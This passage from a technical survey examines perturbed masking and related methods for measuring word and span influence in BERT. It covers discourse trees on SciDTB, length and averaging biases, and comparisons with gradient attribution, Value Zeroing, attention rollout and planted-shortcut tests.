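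Buder-Gröndahl suggests main verbs have a high impact on words throughout the sentence. The main verb constrains the grammatical form of other words and what they can refer to, so BERT may have learned to use it for many predictions. The dark stripe for *different* in Wu and colleagues' heatmap fits this idea, since that adjective is the predicate of its clause.

A word with a high impact on everything will attract dependents even where it has no special relation to them. To see why, split each impact into three parts:

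$$f(x_i, x_j) = a_i + b_j + g_{ij}$$

Here $a_i$ is how easily the prediction of word $i$ changes when any other word is hidden, $b_j$ is how strongly hiding word $j$ affects predictions in general, and $g_{ij}$ is what remains for that particular pair. If $h(i)$ is the head of word $i$ and $n_j$ is the number of words that attach to $j$, the total score of a tree is

$$\sum_{i \neq \text{root}} a_i + \sum_j n_j b_j + \sum_{i \neq \text{root}} g_{i,h(i)}$$

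The first sum is the same for every tree with a given root, so it can't affect which of those trees is chosen. The second sum is larger for trees in which many words attach to a word with a large $b_j$. If the main verb has the largest $b_j$, other words attach to it unless the pair-specific part outweighs that advantage.

Subtracting each column's average from its entries would remove this advantage. Suppose hiding *ends* changes the other predictions by 6 on average and hiding *commercial* changes them by 3. If hiding them changes the prediction for *the* by 7 and 6, respectively, *the* attaches to *ends*. After the subtraction, the values are 1 and 3, so *the* attaches to *commercial*, as in UD.

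Buder-Gröndahl did not try such a correction. If it moved determiners and embedded subjects back to their own phrases, the recursion would be missing because the trees were built from raw impacts, and the matrix would contain more grammar than the trees show. If the words stayed attached to the root, the main verb would have an unusually strong effect on them, and his doubts about the analogy with human grammar would be better supported.

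## Influence between spans of text

BERT learned from passages longer than a sentence, so it may also have learned how clauses and sentences depend on each other. To find out, Wu and colleagues extended perturbed masking to spans, which are runs of adjacent tokens such as phrases, clauses or paragraphs.

Let a document $D$ consist of spans $e_1, \dots, e_N$ that don't overlap, and let $|e_i|$ be the number of tokens in $e_i$. The program masks every token of $e_i$, runs BERT and averages the vectors at the masked positions. It then masks every token of $e_j$ as well, averages the vectors at the positions of $e_i$ again, and takes the Euclidean distance between the two averages:

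$$\bar{\mathbf{u}} = \frac{1}{|e_i|}\sum_{k \in e_i} H_\theta(D \setminus \{e_i\})_k, \qquad \bar{\mathbf{v}} = \frac{1}{|e_i|}\sum_{k \in e_i} H_\theta(D \setminus \{e_i, e_j\})_k, \qquad f(e_i, e_j) = \lVert \bar{\mathbf{u}} - \bar{\mathbf{v}} \rVert$$

The sentence "The road was icy, so the bus was late, and we missed the film" has clauses of four, five and five words, ignoring commas. To measure the bus clause's influence on the film clause, the program first runs BERT with the film clause replaced by five masks. It then runs BERT with the bus clause masked too, so the input is "The road was icy" followed by ten masks. If the output vectors had only two entries, and their averages over the last five positions were (4, 1) in the first run and (1, 5) in the second, the impact would be the distance between those averages, $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$. These numbers are invented, as are the other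 values in this matrix.

| Predicted clause | *road* clause hidden | *bus* clause hidden | *film* clause hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| *road* clause | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| *bus* clause | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| *film* clause | 2 | 5 | 0 |

The highest-scoring tree attaches the bus clause to the road clause and the film clause to the bus clause, for a total of 6 + 5 = 11. In this case, the tree follows the chain of causes.

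### Clauses in scientific abstracts

Yang and Li (2018), in *SciDTB*, divided 798 abstracts of computational linguistics papers into elementary discourse units, which are mostly clauses, and linked the units of each abstract in a dependency tree. To decide which of two related units was the head, annotators imagined deleting each in turn. If readers could still understand almost all of the meaning without a unit, it was the dependent. This resembles perturbed masking, except that the annotators judged meaning, while Dist measures how far vectors move.

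Wu and colleagues used span impacts to build trees for these abstracts, this time without supplying the correct root. The table gives UAS, then the percentage of correct heads, grouped by the number of units between a unit and its head.

| Method | UAS | None between | 1 between | 2 between | 5 between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left chain | 41.5 | 79.5 | – | – | – |
| CLE with Dist | 34.4 | 63.8 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 2.6 |
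| Eisner with Dist | 34.2 | 61.6 | 7.3 | 7.6 | 12.8 |
| Right chain | 10.7 | 20.5 | – | – | – |
| Random BERT | 6.3 | 20.4 | 7.5 | 3.5 | 0.0 |

BERT's trees score far higher than the random network's but seven points lower than the left chain, which attaches every unit to the one before it. The scores of the two chains imply that about 52% of units have a neighbour as their head. Links between neighbours therefore account for about 32 of the Eisner trees' 34.2 points, and longer links for about two. For links with one unit in between, trained BERT does no better than random BERT. The 12.8% for links with five units in between looks more promising, but such links are uncommon and CLE finds few of them.

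The random network's figures are inconsistent. If it found 20.4% of the neighbouring heads, its UAS should be at least 10.6, not 6.3. BERT's lead over it would then be at most 24 points instead of 28.

### Why the left chain wins

Wu and colleagues attribute the left chain's success to the fact that a main clause mostly comes before the clauses that depend on it. The annotation rules also favour the left chain. When two units are equally important, as in a comparison, Yang and Li make the earlier one the head, and when there are several, they link each one to the next. A model could recognise that two clauses belong together and still have no way to know this convention.

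The left chain gets the direction right for 79.5% of neighbouring links without using the text. BERT's trees can miss such a link by reversing it, but UUAS ignores direction and would count the link as correct. Both chains would score about 52 on UUAS, but Wu and colleagues did not report UUAS for this experiment.

Convention doesn't explain all of the shortfall. Two people who annotated the same test abstracts agreed on the head 80.2% of the time, and the better of Yang and Li's supervised parsers reached 70.2%. That parser could learn the conventions from 492 training abstracts, but the text evidently contains enough information to recover many more of the right links than BERT's impacts do.

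In a later study of dialogue, *Discourse Structure Extraction from Pre-Trained and Fine-Tuned Language Models in Dialogues*, Li, Huber and colleagues (2023) avoided the problem of direction by allowing links only to earlier units, because a speaker can't respond to something nobody has said yet. They used chat messages from players of an online game and averaged BART's attention weights over all pairs of tokens in two units. Without further training, BART's F1 was 56.6 at best, compared with 56.8 for a chain that attaches each unit to the previous one. Training BART to put shuffled messages back in order raised the score to 57.2. The evidence is indirect because they used attention instead of masking, but it suggests that knowing the direction can help a method match the chain without beating it by much.

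### What next-sentence training may contribute

BERT also learned to judge whether one passage follows another, and Wu and colleagues suggest that this may be why it links neighbouring units fairly well. They cite *Next Sentence Prediction helps Implicit Discourse Relation Classification within and across Domains*, in which Shi and Demberg (2019) trained BERT to name the relation between two pieces of text that are not joined by a word like *because*. Shi and Demberg first gave some copies of BERT extra training on newspaper text, either with masked words alone or with next-sentence prediction too. The table shows accuracy on eleven types of relation, for two standard ways of dividing the data and for cross-validation.

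| Extra training | First division | Second division | Cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.13 | 53.30 | 49.30 |
| Masked words | 53.39 | 51.28 | 49.32 |
| Masked words and next sentence | 54.82 | 53.23 | 49.35 |

Including the next-sentence task improved results by 1.4 and 2.0 points on the two divisions and made no difference in cross-validation. On the second division, the copy given extra training on both tasks did no better than BERT without extra training. As Shi and Demberg note, all three versions had also learned next-sentence prediction during their original training, so the comparison can't show how BERT would perform without it. Naming the relation between two given units is also a different task from finding which units are related.

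*SpanBERT* (2019), which introduced a model trained to restore runs of adjacent tokens, gives some reason for doubt. Dropping next-sentence prediction raised six of seven benchmark scores, although the format of the training input changed at the same time. Neighbouring discourse units are also often parts of one sentence, and masked-word training alone could teach a model to connect those. Computing span impacts with RoBERTa, which was trained without next-sentence prediction, would be a more direct test.

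### What changes when whole spans are hidden

Hiding two clauses can mask most of a short text. In the example about the bus, it masks ten of the fourteen words, or 71%, while BERT's training replaced about 12% of tokens with masks. The share is smaller in the abstracts. Yang and Li checked a sample of 214 abstracts, which contained 2,772 units, or about 13 per abstract, so hiding two units of average length masks about 15% of the text, close to the share in BERT's training.

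However, the masks come in unbroken runs, which are rare when tokens are masked independently. If each token has a 12% chance of becoming a mask, the chance that five particular neighbours all do is about 1 in 40,000. Models trained on runs of masks might be better suited to this method. *A Simple and Strong Baseline for End-to-End Neural RST-style Discourse Parsing* (2022) found that two such models, SpanBERT and DeBERTa, worked better than BERT as the basis for a supervised discourse parser, and suggested span masking as the reason. The models also differ in other ways, and the experiment did not use impact scores.

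*Reversing the text is not reversing the path* tested BERT at mask rates from 100% down to a single token. In 1,000 texts, BERT never gave the same score to every arrangement it compared. In all five collections of text, its results agreed in direction with those of LLaDA, which was trained at every mask rate. BERT's predictions therefore don't collapse when most of a text is masked, but the paper doesn't claim they are accurate.

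Averaging the vectors causes a separate problem. Suppose that hiding a clause moves one of five vectors by 10 and leaves the other four where they were. The average moves by only 2. If a second vector moves by 10 in the opposite direction, the average doesn't move at all, and the impact is zero although two predictions have changed. For split words, Wu and colleagues average the distances instead of the vectors. Doing the same for spans would give 2 in the first case and 4 in the second. It can never give less than the original formula, because

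$$\lVert \bar{\mathbf{u}} - \bar{\mathbf{v}} \rVert \le \frac{1}{|e_i|}\sum_{k \in e_i} \lVert \mathbf{u}_k - \mathbf{v}_k \rVert$$

They did not report a comparison of the two versions on the abstracts, so how much information the averaging loses is unknown.

Averaging also makes the score depend on a span's length. If the vectors in a span all move by the same amount but in unrelated directions, their average moves by that amount divided by $\sqrt{|e_i|}$. The measured impact on a span of 16 tokens is then half that on a span of four. Hiding a long span removes more context and probably changes the other predictions more. Long spans would therefore have large values in their columns and small ones in their rows. Spans with large column values tend to get more dependents, as the main verbs did in the sentence trees. Small row values make a span more likely to be chosen as the root when the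 program is free to choose one, because the root's own row doesn't count towards the total. A long clause could therefore end up at the top of the tree just because of its length.

Nobody has tested this prediction on the discourse trees, but Li and Lu found a strong effect of length in their tests for phrases, where real phrases should get low scores. Longer runs of words got lower scores whether or not they were phrases. Li and Lu therefore compared each run only with others of the same length in the same sentence. If $d(i,j)$ is the score for words $i$ to $j$, the adjusted score is

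$$\hat{d}(i,j) = \frac{d(i,j)}{\sqrt{\sum_{j'-i' = j-i} d(i',j')^2}}$$

The length adjustment works because they scored every possible run of tokens, so there are many runs of each length. An abstract with 13 fixed units, however, may have only one unit of 17 tokens, and that unit's adjusted score would always be 1.

Li and Lu also avoided long runs of masks by using a single [MASK] for each stretch of text they hid. Hiding the phrase by replacing it was the least useful of their three manipulations for BERT. Without this step, F1 fell from 49.0 to 47.2, compared with 44.2 without masking the surrounding text and 40.9 without movement.

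*Information-Theoretic Storage Cost in Sentence Comprehension* (2026) measures a word's influence on a later span of text without averaging vectors. It masks everything from a given point in a sentence onwards and compares BERT's predictions for the masked part with an earlier word visible and with that word masked. It measures the change at each position by KL divergence, which is zero for identical sets of probabilities and grows as they differ. Adding up these values prevents opposite changes from cancelling, but tends to give larger totals for longer masked parts. It also treats the masked words as independent of each other, which the paper calls a strong assumption.

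### Sentences and turns in newer models

Recent studies measure influence between longer spans in models that generate text from left to right. These models predict each sentence before it appears in their input, so it doesn't need to be hidden first. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied a 14-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning before answering, using 20 solutions to ten difficult mathematics problems. The solutions averaged 144 sentences each. For each sentence, they blocked all attention to it from later tokens and measured the KL divergence between the new and original predictions, averaging its logarithm over the tokens of each later sentence. Blocking attention adds no mask tokens, but it could still put the model in a state that never occurred in training.

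To check for this, Bogdan and colleagues compared the results with a second measure. They had the model continue its reasoning 100 times from the point just before a sentence, and recorded how much less often a later sentence appeared, in the same or similar words, when the model wrote something different at that point. The rank correlation between the two measures averaged 0.20, and 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Bogdan and colleagues consider these correlations substantial, because the second measure is noisy and also captures indirect effects. The correlation was positive in 19 of the 20 solutions, but too weak for one measure to replace the other.

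*OBC-Prune* (2026) also blocks attention to one sentence at a time, to help decide which parts of a reasoning model to remove. It averages the change over all later tokens. It then corrects for position by subtracting the average effect of the preceding sentences, on the grounds that earlier sentences can influence more of the text. The formula does not correct for the length of the blocked sentence.

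In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's own earlier replies affect its final answer in conversations where a user reveals a task bit by bit. When they replaced all of those replies with the word "Acknowledged", scores rose by an average of 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1, over 2,973 conversations with five models. The replacement also made the conversations much shorter, so for 264 of them, they repeated the word until each replacement was as long as the original reply. In these 264, scores rose by 0.068 with the long replacements and 0.069 with the short ones, so the shorter text does not explain the improvement.

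They also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations where the model had done worse than when it received the whole task at once. At least one replacement improved the result in 63.7% of these conversations, although most replacements changed nothing. This figure is hard to interpret because each conversation had about six chances to improve. In pass-or-fail tasks, every selected conversation had failed, so a replacement could only help or make no difference.

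A similar control would suit perturbed masking. Besides hiding $e_j$, the program could hide $R$ random runs of tokens, $c_1, \dots, c_R$, that are as long as $e_j$, lie outside both spans and are about as far from $e_i$. Subtracting their average impact gives

$$f_{\text{adj}}(e_i, e_j) = f(e_i, e_j) - \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} f(e_i, c_r)$$

Suppose that hiding a clause of 12 tokens has an impact of 6, and hiding random runs of 12 tokens has an average impact of 5. Hiding a clause of four tokens has an impact of 4, compared with an average of 2 for random runs of four tokens. Subtracting the random average gives the short clause an adjusted impact of 2 and the long clause only 1, although the long clause has the greater raw impact. Because the random runs add as many masks as the clause does, the subtraction would also remove much of the effect of the mask rate. With ten random runs per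 pair, an abstract of 13 units would need 1,560 forward passes through BERT in addition to the usual 91.

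## Comparison with gradient-based measures

Perturbed masking needs many runs of BERT because it tests every pair of words separately. Gradients measure influence with less computation. To measure how the prediction of *Sunday* depends on the other words in "It closed on Sunday", a program masks *Sunday*, runs BERT once and then works backwards through the network. This backward pass calculates how quickly the output at the masked position would change in response to a very small change in each visible word's input vector. Training a network uses the same calculation, so standard software includes it.

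### Turning a gradient into a score

Each token enters BERT as a vector called its embedding. Let $\mathbf{e}_j$ be the embedding of token $j$, and let $F$ be a single number that BERT computes at masked position $i$, such as the probability of the true word. The gradient $\nabla_{\mathbf{e}_j} F$ is a list of 768 rates, one for each entry of $\mathbf{e}_j$. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, tested three common ways of turning this list into a score:

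$$\text{gradient norm} = \lVert \nabla_{\mathbf{e}_j} F \rVert_2$$

$$\text{gradient times input} = \nabla_{\mathbf{e}_j} F \cdot \mathbf{e}_j$$

$$\text{integrated gradients} = (\mathbf{e}_j - \mathbf{b}_j) \cdot \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_{\mathbf{e}_j} F\!\left(\mathbf{b} + \tfrac{k}{m}(\mathbf{e} - \mathbf{b})\right)$$

The gradient norm is the length of the gradient vector, and it measures how sensitive the output is to the most effective small change. Gradient times input estimates how much $F$ would fall if the embedding shrank to zero, assuming the gradient stayed constant. Integrated gradients avoid this assumption by averaging the gradients as all the embeddings move in $m$ equal steps from a baseline input $\mathbf{b}$, which represents missing information, to their actual values.

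$F$ can also be a logit, the score BERT gives a word before converting scores into probabilities. If the output is the whole representation $\mathbf{h}_i$ instead of one number, the rates of change form a 768 × 768 matrix, the Jacobian $J_{ij} = \partial \mathbf{h}_i / \partial \mathbf{e}_j$.

### Small changes and whole words

Perturbed masking also changes one embedding, from $\mathbf{e}_j$ to the embedding of [MASK], here $\mathbf{m}$. If the two embeddings were very close, the gradient would predict the result:

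$$\text{Dist} \approx \lVert J_{ij}(\mathbf{m} - \mathbf{e}_j) \rVert, \qquad \text{Prob} \approx \nabla_{\mathbf{e}_j} p \cdot (\mathbf{e}_j - \mathbf{m})$$

The approximation for Prob is gradient times input with [MASK] in place of the zero vector. The error in both formulas shrinks with the square of the distance between the embeddings.

Replacing *on* with [MASK] is not a small change, however. It moves the embedding all the way from one vocabulary entry to another, and the rates can change a great deal along the way. Adding up the rates over the whole path gives the exact value:

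$$\text{Prob} = \int_0^1 \nabla_{\mathbf{e}_j} p\big(\mathbf{m} + t(\mathbf{e}_j - \mathbf{m})\big) \cdot (\mathbf{e}_j - \mathbf{m}) \, dt$$

Prob equals integrated gradients on a path that starts from [MASK] and changes only token $j$. Standard integrated gradients changes every token at once, so most of its gradients come from inputs in which the rest of the context is also partly missing. With enough steps, its token scores add up to $F(\mathbf{e}) - F(\mathbf{b})$, while Prob scores don't have to add up to any particular total.

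The gradient norm can differ from Prob even for small changes, because masking moves the embedding in only one direction. For example, if the gradient is (3, 4) and $\mathbf{e}_j - \mathbf{m}$ is (4, −3), the gradient norm is 5, but the first-order estimate of Prob is 3 × 4 − 4 × 3 = 0.

The difference between small and large changes is clearest when a model is already almost certain. Take a model that chooses between two words, with two cues that each add 4 to the logit $z$ of the correct word:

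$$p = \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}, \qquad z = 4x_1 + 4x_2$$

Here $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 1 when the cue is visible and 0 when it is hidden. With both cues visible, $z$ is 8 and $p$ is 0.9997. The curve is almost flat at this point, which researchers call saturation.

| Measure | Using the probability $p$ | Using the logit $z$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input, each cue | 0.0013 | 4 |
| Removing one cue | 0.018 | 4 |
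| Integrated gradients from zero, each cue | 0.25 | 4 |
| Removing both cues | 0.50 | 8 |

Gradient times input is $4\sigma(8)(1 - \sigma(8))$, or 0.0013. Removing one cue lowers $p$ by 13 times as much, but this is still a small fraction of the effect of removing both, because the remaining cue supports the answer. Integrated gradients divide the joint effect equally between the two cues. If we weaken one cue by only 1%, the gradient predicts the change in $p$ to within about 2%.

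In this example, all the measures agree if we use the logit $z$, because it is a simple sum. Real networks also contain nonlinear functions in their hidden layers, so using logits doesn't remove every kind of saturation.

Saturation at the output is less harmful than it looks in the table if we only want to rank the context words for one predicted word. It multiplies all their gradients by the same factor, $\sigma(z)(1 - \sigma(z))$, which leaves their order unchanged. But when a program chooses a tree by adding up scores for different predicted words, a confident prediction has little effect on the choice because its gradients are small for every context word.

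### Cost and other practical differences

The amount of computation depends on the gradient score. The table shows how much is needed to score every pair of tokens in a text, measured in forward runs of BERT on that text. Each backward pass counts as two forward runs, based on the common rule of thumb that it takes twice as long.

| Method | 20 tokens | 100 tokens | 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
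| Gradient norm, or gradient times input | 60 | 300 | 1,500 |
| Perturbed masking | 210 | 5,050 | 125,250 |
| Integrated gradients, 100 steps | 6,000 | 30,000 | 150,000 |
| Full Jacobian | 30,740 | 153,700 | 768,500 |

Simple gradients save little time over perturbed masking on a short sentence but a lot on a long document. Integrated gradients with 100 steps need more computation than perturbed masking at every length in the table. The full Jacobian, the closest counterpart to Dist, needs the most because it takes a backward pass for each of the 768 output entries. Its norm can be estimated with much less computation from a few random combinations of those entries.

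The measures also differ in whether they distinguish helpful words from misleading ones, what they use in place of a missing word, and how much access to the model they need.

| Method | Has a sign | Stand-in for the missing word | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | No | None | Internal computation |
| Gradient times input | Yes | Zero vector, implicitly | Internal computation |
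| Integrated gradients | Yes | Any baseline the researcher chooses | Internal computation |
| Dist | No | [MASK] | Output vectors |
| Prob and CPMI | Yes | [MASK] | Output probabilities |

Someone who can only send text to a model and read its probabilities can compute Prob but not a gradient. However, the gradient norm doesn't require replacing the context word, so doubts about whether [MASK] is neutral don't apply to that word.

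### Gradients of BERT's representations

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, used gradients to measure how much each input token contributes to the vector at each position of BERT. Their method, Hidden Token Attribution, divides the size of each Jacobian by the total for all input tokens:

$$c_{ij} = \frac{\lVert J_{ij} \rVert}{\sum_l \lVert J_{il} \rVert}$$

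The contributions to each vector add up to 1. Brunner and colleagues applied the method to every layer of BERT, using the same model size as Wu and colleagues. A token's contribution to the vector at its own position fell steadily from layer to layer, but it usually remained the largest. Most of the information from other tokens came from nearby ones. Because BERT's attention can reach any position in the text, Brunner and colleagues concluded that the model must have learned to favor nearby tokens.

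This agrees with the short stripes near the diagonal in Wu and colleagues' heatmaps. But the two methods measure different things. Brunner and colleagues left the word at position $i$ visible, so BERT didn't have to predict it from the context.

Brunner and colleagues also gave a mathematical reason to avoid raw attention weights. Each of BERT's attention heads works with vectors of 64 entries, so when a text has more than 64 tokens, different sets of weights can produce the same output. Gradients and masking avoid this problem because both depend only on how the output responds to the input. *Telling BERT's full story* (2020) later applied Hidden Token Attribution to single attention heads, separately calculating how much the previous layer's vectors and the original tokens contribute to each head's output.

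Masking can also be used to estimate a Jacobian. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) studied models that predict text from left to right and give much of their attention to a marker at the start of the text. In a typical prompt for the largest Llama 3.1 model, this marker received almost 80% of the attention. They suspected that the marker limits how far information spreads between the other tokens, and used the norm of the Jacobian to define that spread.

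For Gemma 7B, the norm was estimated by changing one word, for example *greatest* to *best*, and recording how much the vectors at every position and layer changed. The change spread much further when the marker at the start of the text was removed.

Replacing *greatest* with *best* probably changes the input less than masking does, because the words have similar meanings, but it is still a finite change in one direction. If $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ is the difference between the two embeddings and $J$ is the Jacobian, the experiment estimates $\lVert J\boldsymbol{\delta} \rVert$, which can be small even when another change of the same size would have a large effect. When Dist is used to estimate the size of $J$, it has the same limitation.

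### How masking redirects attention

Removing the marker from Gemma's input also made the attention between the remaining tokens much more even. This extreme case illustrates a general objection to measuring influence by changing the input. Masking a word changes its query and key as well as its value vector, so attention can shift from the masked word to the others.

A small example shows how this can distort a score. Suppose that an attention head gives token $j$ a weight of 0.6 and two other tokens 0.2 each, and that their value vectors have a single entry, 2 for token $j$ and 5 and 0 for the others. The output is

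$$0.6 \times 2 + 0.2 \times 5 + 0.2 \times 0 = 2.2$$

Token $j$ contributes 1.2 of the head's output. If masking it lowers its value to 0 and its weight to 0.2, and the other tokens' weights rise to 0.4 each, the new output is 0.4 × 5 = 2.0. The output changes by only 0.2 because the head now takes more information from another token.

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* therefore proposed Value Zeroing, which sets the value vector of token $j$ to zero in one layer and keeps all the queries and keys as they were. In the example this lowers the output to 1.0, a change of exactly 1.2. If $\tilde{\mathbf{x}}_i$ is the layer's normal output at position $i$ and $\tilde{\mathbf{x}}_i^{\neg j}$ is its output without that value vector, the score is the distance between them:

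$$C_{ij} = d\big(\tilde{\mathbf{x}}_i, \tilde{\mathbf{x}}_i^{\neg j}\big)$$

Value Zeroing is better suited to measuring how much information a layer moves from one position to another. But a measure of how a word affects BERT's prediction should include the redirected attention, which is part of that effect. Value Zeroing also replaces a value vector with zeros, which BERT never had to work with during training, and masking avoids this problem. Finally, Value Zeroing scores one layer at a time, so these scores must be combined to get one for the whole network.

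### Sentences with a known cue

The same paper compared Value Zeroing with gradients on agreement sentences from BLiMP, a set of English sentence pairs, each with one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence. In "The pictures of some hat [MASK] scaring Marcus", BERT must choose between *were* and *is*. Only *pictures* determines the answer, so a good measure should give it a high score. *Hat* is an attractor, a noun that could mislead the model because its number differs from the subject's.

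Raw attention identified the cue words less well than random scores did. Gradient-based scores identified them only in the early layers. In every layer, Value Zeroing gave them more weight than the other methods did. It also performed best on two other masked models, RoBERTa and the generator from ELECTRA.

A second test used a probe. For each layer, the probe predicted from the vector at the masked position whether the missing word should be singular or plural. Its score was

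$$\text{compression} = \frac{N \log_2 K}{\text{MDL}}$$

where $N$ is the number of examples, $K$ is the number of classes (two), and MDL is the number of bits needed to encode the correct labels with the probe's help. Guessing gives a compression of 1. In a copy of BERT with further training on the task, compression jumped from 1.52 to 1.72 at layer 4 and from 2.03 to 2.45 at layer 9. Value Zeroing also gave the cue words more weight in these two layers.

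The first two columns of numbers below show the rank correlation, across layers, between the probe's score and the weight each method gives to the cue words. The last two compare each method with blank-out scores, which measure the effect of removing a word. DeepLIFT, which is related to gradient methods, compares the network's activity on the actual input with its activity on a reference input.

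| Method | Probe, pretrained | Probe, further trained | Blank-out, pretrained | Blank-out, further trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value Zeroing | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| DeepLIFT | −0.97 | −1.00 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.86 | −0.77 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| Gradient times input | −0.96 | −0.99 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Attention weighted by vector length | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Raw attention | 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.10 | −0.07 |
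| Random scores | −0.07 | −0.02 | −0.01 | 0.00 |

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* concludes from the negative correlations that gradients are unreliable for studying individual layers. But a correct gradient could also produce a negative correlation. The probe measures how much information about number has reached the masked position, which grows with depth. The gradient measures how much the final prediction still depends on the vector at the position of *pictures*, which matters less once BERT has copied the number to the masked position. If all the copying took place in layer 4, the gradient would fall after that layer while the probe's score rose. With so few layers, any steady decline in the gradient gives a correlation close to −1.

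This defence of the gradients is only partly convincing. The jump at layer 9 suggests that some copying happens late, in which case the gradient should remain high until then. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi et al., 2021) likewise found that BERT mixes a relatively large amount of context into [MASK] positions in the middle and later layers. Still, the test mainly concerns individual layers. A gradient with respect to the original embeddings covers the whole network, as perturbed masking does, so the blank-out columns are more relevant to comparing the two methods.

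### Blank-out scores as a standard

The blank-out score of a word is the drop in the probability of the correct answer when the token for unknown words replaces it:

$$B_j = p(y \mid \mathbf{e}) - p(y \mid \mathbf{e} \setminus \mathbf{e}_j)$$

In the agreement sentences, the probability covers only the correct and incorrect verbs, so it equals $\sigma$ from the saturation example applied to the difference between their logits.

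Blank-out replaces only one word, while perturbed masking hides two in turn. In the agreement sentences, the task has already hidden the verb, so the blank-out scores resemble one row of a Prob matrix. But blank-out uses a different replacement token, covers only two possible answers, and has no counterpart to Dist, which gave the best trees.

Using blank-out as the standard also favours methods that remove something. Value Zeroing removes a word's value vectors and blank-out removes the word, while a gradient measures the effect of a very small change. Some of Value Zeroing's lead may therefore come from its similarity to the standard. Its correlation with blank-out is only 0.06 higher than DeepLIFT's for pretrained BERT and 0.02 higher after further training, and it reaches at most 0.31.

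The sentence about the hat shows another weakness of the standard. *Pictures* has a blank-out score of 0.99, so BERT must give *were* a probability of at least 0.99 when all the words are visible. Removing *hat* could then raise that probability by at most 0.01, however strongly *hat* favours *is*. The paper describes it as surprising that gradient-based methods highlight *hat*. Those methods may be wrong, but blank-out couldn't have revealed a strong misleading influence in this sentence.

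Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, had earlier used both blank-out and gradients as standards of comparison. They trained a small six-layer network to predict whether the next verb should be singular or plural after openings such as "the key to the cabinets". They then traced attention back to the input words in two ways. Attention rollout multiplies the attention weights along each path through the layers and adds up the products. Attention flow treats the weights as pipe capacities and calculates how much could flow from each word.

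| Attention measure, last layer | Correlation with blank-out | Correlation with gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| Rollout | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| Flow | 0.70 | 0.61 |

These are averages over 2,000 sentences, with standard deviations of 0.22 to 0.39, so agreement varied widely between sentences. For DistilBERT trained to classify film reviews, the correlations with gradients were only 0.09, 0.13 and 0.14.

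Abnar and Zuidema never correlated blank-out with gradients directly, and their figures don't settle how well the two agree. If a measure has a rank correlation of 0.7 with one list and 0.6 with another, the correlation between the two lists can be as low as

$$0.7 \times 0.6 - \sqrt{(1 - 0.7^2)(1 - 0.6^2)} \approx -0.15$$

Rollout, as Abnar and Zuidema defined it, also gives equal weight to each layer's attention output and to the vector the layer received, which it passes on through a residual (or skip) connection. This assumption is questionable, and it matters here because *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* used rollout to combine the layers for Value Zeroing. Kobayashi and colleagues found that in BERT, information from other tokens made up only 18.8% of an attention block's output on average, compared with 48.6% under the equal split. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*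 disputes this way of counting because the vector that a layer passes on already contains context from earlier layers.

The more general problem is that both standards come from the same network as the scores they are used to test, as *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) points out about Abnar and Zuidema's study. A better test would use texts in which researchers already know which words matter.

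### Gradients with [MASK] as the baseline

*Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) provides the closest gradient counterpart to Prob. It uses integrated gradients with the [MASK] embedding as the baseline, treating it as a word with no information. For agreement sentences, $F$ was the logit of the correct verb minus the logit of the wrong one, so converting logits to probabilities couldn't cause saturation.

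In the example sentences analysed, subjects pushed BERT towards the correct verb and attractors pushed it away. Dist has no sign, so it would not distinguish these effects. The word *that* also sometimes acted as a cue. In sentences with a singular subject, its influence followed the same route through the network as the subject's, as if BERT were processing it as a singular pronoun, although in a sentence such as "the farmer that the parents love is tall" it only introduces a clause.

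Lu and colleagues then traced each word's influence through the network, choosing the most influential vector in each layer. To check the routes, they kept only the vectors on helpful routes and set the rest to zero. On sentences like the one about the farmer, the reduced network was 96% accurate, the same as the full one. Accuracy was 61% when they chose routes by attention weights and 55% when they chose them at random.

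This is good evidence that gradients can locate vectors that matter for the prediction. However, Lu and colleagues made the test easier by using the correct answer to decide which routes were helpful, so the selection could also discard whatever misled the network. On sentences that test the gender of words like *himself*, the reduced network scored 99%, while the full one scored 73%. The test therefore shows that the selected vectors are enough to produce the right answer, but it doesn't show that they account for everything BERT does with the sentence.

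### Shortcuts planted in the training data

Bastings and colleagues avoided the need for a standard taken from the network by deciding in advance which words would matter. They added artificial examples to three collections of texts: short film reviews, long film reviews and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. Each artificial example contained special tokens that determined its label, following one of three rules:

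- a single token gives the label;
- a token gives the label only if a second special token is also present;
- two tokens give the label by the order in which they appear.

After training on the mixed data, BERT was at least 99.7% accurate on every set of new examples in which only the special tokens predicted the label. Models trained without the artificial examples were 50% accurate, no better than chance. BERT must therefore have relied on the special tokens, so a score passes the test if it ranks them above all other words.

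The table shows precision, the share of top-ranked tokens that were special tokens, as a range over the three collections. LIME, the removal method in this comparison, hides random sets of words up to 3,000 times per text, then fits a linear formula that predicts BERT's output from which words are visible.

| Method | Single token | Token with a second token | Order of two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
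| Gradient norm | 0.99 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.96–1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–0.58 | 0.31–0.50 |
| Integrated gradients, [MASK] baseline | 0.69–0.99 | 0.50–0.62 | 0.47–0.71 |
| LIME, unknown-word token | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 0.71–0.78 |
| LIME, [MASK] | 0.93–0.99 | 0.58–0.76 | 0.67–0.78 |

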